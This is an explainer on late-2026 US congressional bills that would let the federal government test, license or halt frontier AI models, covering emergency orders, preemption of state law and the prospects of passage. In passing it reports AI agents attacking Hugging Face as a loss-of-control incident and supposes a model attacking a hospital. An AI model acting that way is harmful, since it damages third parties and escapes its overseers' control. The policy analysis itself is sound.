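The focus on hacking was clearly a choice, made soon after people saw from Mythos what a model could do to software. The omission matters less than it seems to, because the federal review is voluntary and the state laws cover biological weapons and loss of control. Still, early access may be more important in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can often fix a flaw within days of hearing about it, but nobody can protect the public from a new pathogen that fast.

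## What would the bills before Congress change?

Three serious proposals would let the federal government block the release of a dangerous model, but as of early December 2026 Congress has passed none of them. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release it covers. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet federal safety standards, and the FRONTIER Act would rely mostly on outside assessments, with emergency orders for the worst cases.

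All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations for advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The bills differ mainly in who does the testing and whether a launch has to wait for it.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | July bill in House committees; revision outlined in November | House discussion draft | Introduced in the Senate |
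| Who is covered | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties for richer companies | Frontier developers, including their internal use of models | Developers of advanced models |
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company | Private verifiers |
| Does release need approval? | No | No general license, but models must meet federal standards | Yes |
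| Who can block a model | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | New Commerce regulator |
| On what finding | Imminent catastrophic risk | Unacceptable danger | Danger, or no approval |
| Do stronger state laws survive? | Yes, since the November revision | Yes | Yes |

### The FRONTIER Act

Rep. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Rep. Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the House sent the bill to two committees that day. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee session on the bill in September and for new language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

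On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version of the July bill and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports two changes. Federal rules would become a minimum that states can exceed, and the bill would recognize a new kind of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains a more powerful successor on its own. Some other details may also have changed.

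The July bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, sorts companies that have trained a frontier model into three tiers based on their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. A company in a higher tier also has all the duties of the lower tiers.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model; report incidents within 72 hours |
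| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The bill gives the compute threshold as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the sponsors meant 10^26, the figure the states use.

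Commerce could raise the bill's training-compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. A model more capable than any existing one, but trained efficiently with 2.4 × 10^25 operations, would fall outside the entire bill, including its emergency powers, and officials would need a new law to act against it. A startup that had spent $3 billion on training but earned only $20 million would have just the basic duties, though Commerce could still issue an emergency order against it.

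The verifiers would decide whether a very large developer's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. They would also look at internal use and report at least every six months. But a bad report would not stop a launch. The developer would have 14 days to say what it plans to do about the problems, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether the plan is adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

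The bill defines a reportable incident more broadly than California does. It includes any loss of control over a frontier model and any theft of its unpublished weights, even if no one is hurt. Under that definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of the July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the one in California's SB 53.

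This wording requires the risk to be imminent, but arguably not the harm itself. The Commerce Department could argue that a model able to help amateurs make a pathogen presents the risk as soon as it is ready for release. The developer would reply that this reading leaves the word "imminent" with almost no effect.

The bill doesn't count a risk from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI foundation model. Under this rule, it would have helped Anthropic's defense of Fable in June that the reported vulnerabilities were already known, but not that rival models could find them too.

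A developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the Secretary serves a provisional order, unless the danger is too urgent. If the Secretary serves the order on June 1, 2027, the developer has until June 11 to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by July 11, and the provisional order lapses by July 16. Before then, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding.

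Under this bill, no court could review the evidence for the provisional order until a final order replaced it, though the developer could argue in court that the statute itself is unconstitutional. A shutdown as long as Commerce's 18-day restrictions on Anthropic could therefore begin and end without ordinary judicial review.

In other ways the developer would be much better off than Anthropic was. At the hearing, Commerce would have to share all the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. The federal trial court in Washington could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or contrary to law, which export law largely prevents. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

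The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over a restriction imposed for that reason by other means. This seems to be a response to the June export order, but it would not clearly cover a similar order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence might get the models. If an official gave that reason again, a judge would have to decide whether the real concern was what the model could do.

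An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, so for open weights it would have to come before the upload.

### The SAFE AI Act

Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of their bill on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft was out by early December. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three.

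Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them to customers or their own staff. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Testing before internal use would extend oversight to models that developers keep for themselves, which most current rules don't cover.

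The draft would also let CAISI make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bounds are the part of the three bills that comes closest to restricting a model for being too capable, because a company could violate them by improving its models too quickly, even if nobody had shown that the newest one was dangerous.

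A separate part would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That seems to fit the Hugging Face attack well. It fits less well when a model attacks a hospital on a criminal's instructions, because the developer could argue that the model did what its user intended.

The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the act became law, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the president signed the act on June 1, 2027, companies could keep releasing models without meeting its standards until December 2028. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, only about two months after the broad launch of GPT-5.6. At a similar pace, companies would release several generations of models before the standards applied.

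Some delay is hard to avoid, since the government would have to write the standards and hire people who can test models against them. Until then, the Secretary could halt models but might lack good independent evidence about which ones to halt.

### The MONITOR Act

Of the three bills, only Schiff's would create a full licensing regime. No one could release an advanced model without approval, and private verification organizations would do the testing. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require independent monitors inside every AI company.

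Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The bill would keep the current sequence, in which officials look at a model while the company waits, but a launch without approval would become unlawful.

A license would have one clear advantage for open weights, because the check would come before publication by default. Under the other two bills, an official might have to notice the danger and act before the developer uploaded the weights.

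Developers would also benefit from a license if it came with published criteria and a deadline. Unless Congress provided otherwise, a company refused a license could challenge the decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which OpenAI could not do with an informal request in June. But a licensing system would also raise the hardest constitutional questions.

### Earlier and narrower proposals

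Dozens of other AI bills are before Congress, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Only a few would affect whether a company can release a frontier model.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would forbid deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer took part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The developer would have to hand over materials on request, but the model would not have to pass the tests.

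The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, was the starting point for the FRONTIER Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have required all large frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers, not just the very large ones. The draft's three-year ban on state laws about model development drew much of the criticism.

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require a guaranteed way to shut down advanced models. Lieu's office cites the Hugging Face attack and the June order against Anthropic, for which it says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". The requirement would help with hosted models but not with open weights people had already downloaded.

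Stan reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, whereas none of the three newer bills would override a stronger state law. Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were apparently negotiating this bill. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described it as a long way from a deal.

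Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar went furthest that month, announcing a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would only direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. This would give Congress better information but would not stop a release.

### What the companies want, and what their critics say

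Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, set out his own plan in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The plan overlaps most with the SAFE AI Act, which also has resident evaluators and limits on pace. But the proposed wait applies to a company's use of a new model for its own research. It would not by itself delay the model's public release, and a company might release a model first and use it to develop the next one later.

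David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The worry is reasonable for a licensing system, because a large company can pay for lawyers and tests and withstand delays more easily than a startup can, and the regulator may come to depend on the large company's expertise.

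This argument is less convincing against the FRONTIER Act, whose verification duty would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. If anything, the bill is lenient toward smaller companies with dangerous models. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would also bind whichever company had the strongest model, which could well be Anthropic.

Free-market critics object to the audits themselves. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a tech industry group, said the June draft's audits and data-sharing rules could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill partly addresses this concern. It would let developers impose security rules on verifiers and redact trade secrets from published reports, and it would exempt the full reports from freedom-of-information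 requests. A verifier could still leak information.

Supporters of open models object to approval before release for a different reason. A regulator assessing open weights would have to consider what strangers might do after removing the safeguards. Nobody yet has a rigorous way to estimate that, so a cautious regulator could refuse nearly every strong open model.

The July bill would also affect open releases. It treats publishing the weights of an existing model as potentially a "substantial modification", so a company that already sold hosted access might need a new risk report before posting the weights. The company could still post them on the same day as the report.

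Some people close to the industry support the FRONTIER Act. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised it for relying on competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The July text limits that accountability. A verifier whose assessment missed a catastrophe would be immune from lawsuits, except over deaths or serious injuries caused by its willful misconduct. Accountability would therefore depend mainly on the threat of losing its license.

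Safety groups have objected mainly to the preemption of state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework proposed so far but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so much state law. The narrower July version barred "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supported the bill, described this as affecting new state laws. But the text also said states could not "enforce" such obligations, so a developer might have used it to challenge existing laws.

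Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to that clause and to the lack of a route for whistleblowers. Trahan's November revision addresses the first objection. The change matters because California has since proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in labs, which a ban on stronger state laws could have blocked.

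The slow start dates are now the bigger complaint. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay "a very, very long wait" and the bill's biggest problem. The July FRONTIER bill would not bring testing any sooner. Commerce would have 180 days to write rules for verifiers. Once the first suitable verifier is licensed, very large developers would have up to a year to hire one. The bill's emergency orders would have no waiting period.

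### Could any of this become law?

The current Congress has very little time left. It ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Some Democrats feared in October that Republicans would use the weeks after the election to push through a bill of their own. Agreement on a narrow measure is possible, because Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee with primary jurisdiction over the FRONTIER Act, has said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

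Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January they can decide which bills get hearings and votes. That helps all three proposals, which each have a Democratic lead sponsor, and probably makes a sweeping ban on state AI laws less likely.

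Democrats don't have enough votes to pass a bill by themselves. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so they would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. With every member voting, that is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators in addition to every Democrat now counted. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor.

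A veto is a real possibility. On November 19 Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). At times he has been less hostile. Earlier that month he told reporters that guardrails were acceptable if they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. The accord he signed with AI companies in September says it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law.

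Whether Trump would sign a bill would depend as much on its contents as on his attitude at the time. In March the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws, but none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would also take away some of the freedom that the administration used in June. A bill that Trump would sign might therefore have to limit state laws, which could reduce its support among Democrats and safety groups. Sponsors could instead attach their text to a bill the president badly wants, such as the annual defense bill, so that a veto would block both.

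Congress doesn't need the president's signature to investigate. Lau and colleagues are tracking promises from incoming committee chairs to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House, and the new majority will be able to issue subpoenas from January. The administration could resist the subpoenas in court, but Congress may well see the unpublished framework for reviewing models before it manages to replace it.
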